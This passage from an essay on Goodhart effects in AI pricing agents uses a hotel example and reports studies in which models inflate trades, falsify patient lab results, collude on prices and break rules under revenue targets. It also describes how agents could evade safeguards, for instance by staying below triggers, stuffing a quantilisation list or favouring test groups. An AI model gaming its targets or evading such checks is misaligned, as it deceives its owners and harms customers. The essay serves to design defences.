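Gao and co-authors expected no adversarial Goodhart in the experiments for their 2022 paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, because the models of that time weren't powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies. The coffee trades show that current models are powerful enough. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in its June 2026 post on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model's measured ability depended on how METR scored the model's cheating.

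An agent that pursues the score for its own sake counts as a second party, so the test for manipulation by drivers and buyers applies to it too. If the score did not count sales to other hotels, an agent would have no reason to swap empty rooms, so the swap is adversarial. The fee is harder to classify because an agent might add it in the mistaken belief that guests won't mind, which would make the failure causal.

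The right fix depends on why the agent failed. Figures on how many guests return will help an agent that misjudged its guests, but an agent that pursues the score regardless can use the same figures to find guests who were never going to come back and charge the fee only to them.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on whether models recognise what they are doing. They tested twelve models in 40 scenarios, each with rules and a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking them. In one, a model changed the laboratory results of 25 patients to fill a clinical trial. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17 of its 80 runs. When the researchers later asked it to judge those runs, it rated 14 as unethical.

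The later judgment doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 recognised the problem while it was acting. But it makes ignorance of the rules an unlikely cause of most of the violations, so more information about the rules probably wouldn't have prevented them. The scenarios don't include pricing, and the models predate GPT-6 Astra.

As models become more capable, some break the rules more often and others don't. GPT-5.1 broke the rules in 6.3% of runs on the same scenarios, far less often than its successor GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus stayed close to zero across versions. In the coffee market, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most without a target and refused every inflated trade when it had one. An owner can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a model carefully, but should repeat the tests with every new version.

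### Warnings and incentives

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions. In the coffee market, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud was enough to stop the trades at inflated prices. But some agents then sold below cost to pursue the revenue target. This was honest but still lost money, because the ban on fraud had not changed the poor target.

A warning had less effect in the DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment. Under the instructions that produced high prices, the average price was 57% of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. Telling the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%, but prices stayed above the competitive price in six of seven runs. A penalty that cut the agents' profits when prices stayed high reduced it to 8%. The agents didn't know the penalty formula, and their plans showed no clear sign that they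 had noticed the penalty. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around the competitive level had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the new competitive price in every run.

This ranking is tentative because each condition had only seven runs of one older model. The two experiments may have differed because the offence was clearer in one than in the other. Selling coffee at 60 times its market price is easy to recognise as a sham, whereas no obvious line separates a high price from one that is too high. The hotel's owner should therefore use instructions for clear prohibitions, such as contacting competitors about prices, and rely on the scoring or the booking system for everything else.

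Penalties differ from most other safeguards because they work better when the agent knows about them. Suppose an audit removes false revenue from the agent's score and deducts the same amount again. If auditors catch a share a of the false sales, each false dollar adds on average

(1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a

to the score, so cheating stops paying once auditors catch more than half. If the audit deducts nine times the false amount, catching one false sale in ten is enough to remove the gain.

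This calculation assumes that the agent cares about its average score. If the agent will be replaced unless it hits a target that it can't reach honestly, cheating is its only chance of success, so the penalties meant to protect the target may not deter it, however large they are.

### What to keep outside the agent

If the booking system rejects bills above a cap, an agent can't exceed the cap even if it has information about it. Other safeguards weaken when the agent has information about them or controls part of the process.

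Quantilisation, which chooses at random among the better options, depends on who writes the list of options. If the owner lists ten acceptable pricing plans and the agent adds ninety versions of the hidden fee, a uniform random draw from the whole list has a 90% chance of selecting a hidden fee. The owner therefore has to supply the list and its probabilities, and a program separate from the agent has to make the draw.

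Random price trials can fail because the agent controls more than the price. If it can see which guests are paying a higher price, it can send them friendlier messages and free upgrades. The higher price will then look harmless, though the same guests might have left without them. The hotel should keep the agent from treating the two groups differently, either by hiding which guests are in which group or by using the same messages for everyone.

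A long-running control group has a similar weakness. An agent scored on the difference between the groups can raise its score by neglecting the control guests, who pay the old prices, so someone else should serve them.

| Safeguard | If the agent knows of it | What to keep outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink estimates | Still works | The full record of tests |
| Confirm the winner on new customers | Still works | The choice of customers and the measurement |
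| Cap prices or keep to the tested range | Still works | A check on total bills, terms and running totals |
| Stop when inputs are abnormal | The agent can stay just below the trigger | The trigger and the data it uses |
| Quantilise | Fails if the agent can fill the list | The list, its probabilities and the draw |
| Set some prices at random | Can fail if the agent treats the groups differently | The assignment of guests |
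| Keep a long-running control group | Can fail if the agent neglects the group | Service to the group |
| Choose a target closer to the goal | Helps, but the agent can exploit the remaining gap | The accounts |
| Withhold the rule | Helps only until the agent infers the rule | The timing of audits |
| Make manipulation unprofitable | Works better, except under a hard target | The audits and deductions |

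The owner should also limit what the agent can do. If the hotel's agent has no way to email other hotels, it can't propose a price agreement or a room swap. This limit also prevents some honest uses, such as finding a room elsewhere for a guest when the hotel is full, but front desk staff can still do that.

### Whether the four-way match survives

Each remedy does the same job when the agent is capable. The owner still needs a fresh sample to check a lucky test result and a comparison group to detect a hidden loss of guests. If an owner applied only one remedy to a simple program, it would usually either stop failing or keep failing in the same way. A capable agent may instead start failing in a different way, as the coffee roasters did when each change to the target led to a new scheme.

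At the hotel, a ban on hidden fees blocks one causal failure, but the agent can still use vouchers. Counting revenue only when guests stay blocks the vouchers, but the agent may then try untested cancellation terms, which risks an extremal failure. If it has no other options left, it can test a thousand offers and report the one that did best by chance. The pressure to reach $246,400 can produce all of these failures, so the primary cause may be the same whichever variety appears first.

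Matching safeguards to the variety of Goodhart effect helps the owner repair a particular failure, but it is not a complete plan for a capable agent. The owner also needs limits on the agent's powers and independent measurement from the start, before any failure has shown which variety to expect. Once a failure occurs, its variety helps the owner decide what to measure and which limit to tighten.

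With all these safeguards in place, the hotel's agent can raise revenue to about $224,500 and will miss its target by $21,900. The owner has to accept that shortfall. Ling and colleagues found that some agents followed the rules at first but began to break them as targets rose over 30 periods. In *EAIR*, individually permitted payments together exceeded the cap in 70.0% of runs, and stronger pressure raised that share to 86.7%, while the success rate on the service target stayed at 7.3%.
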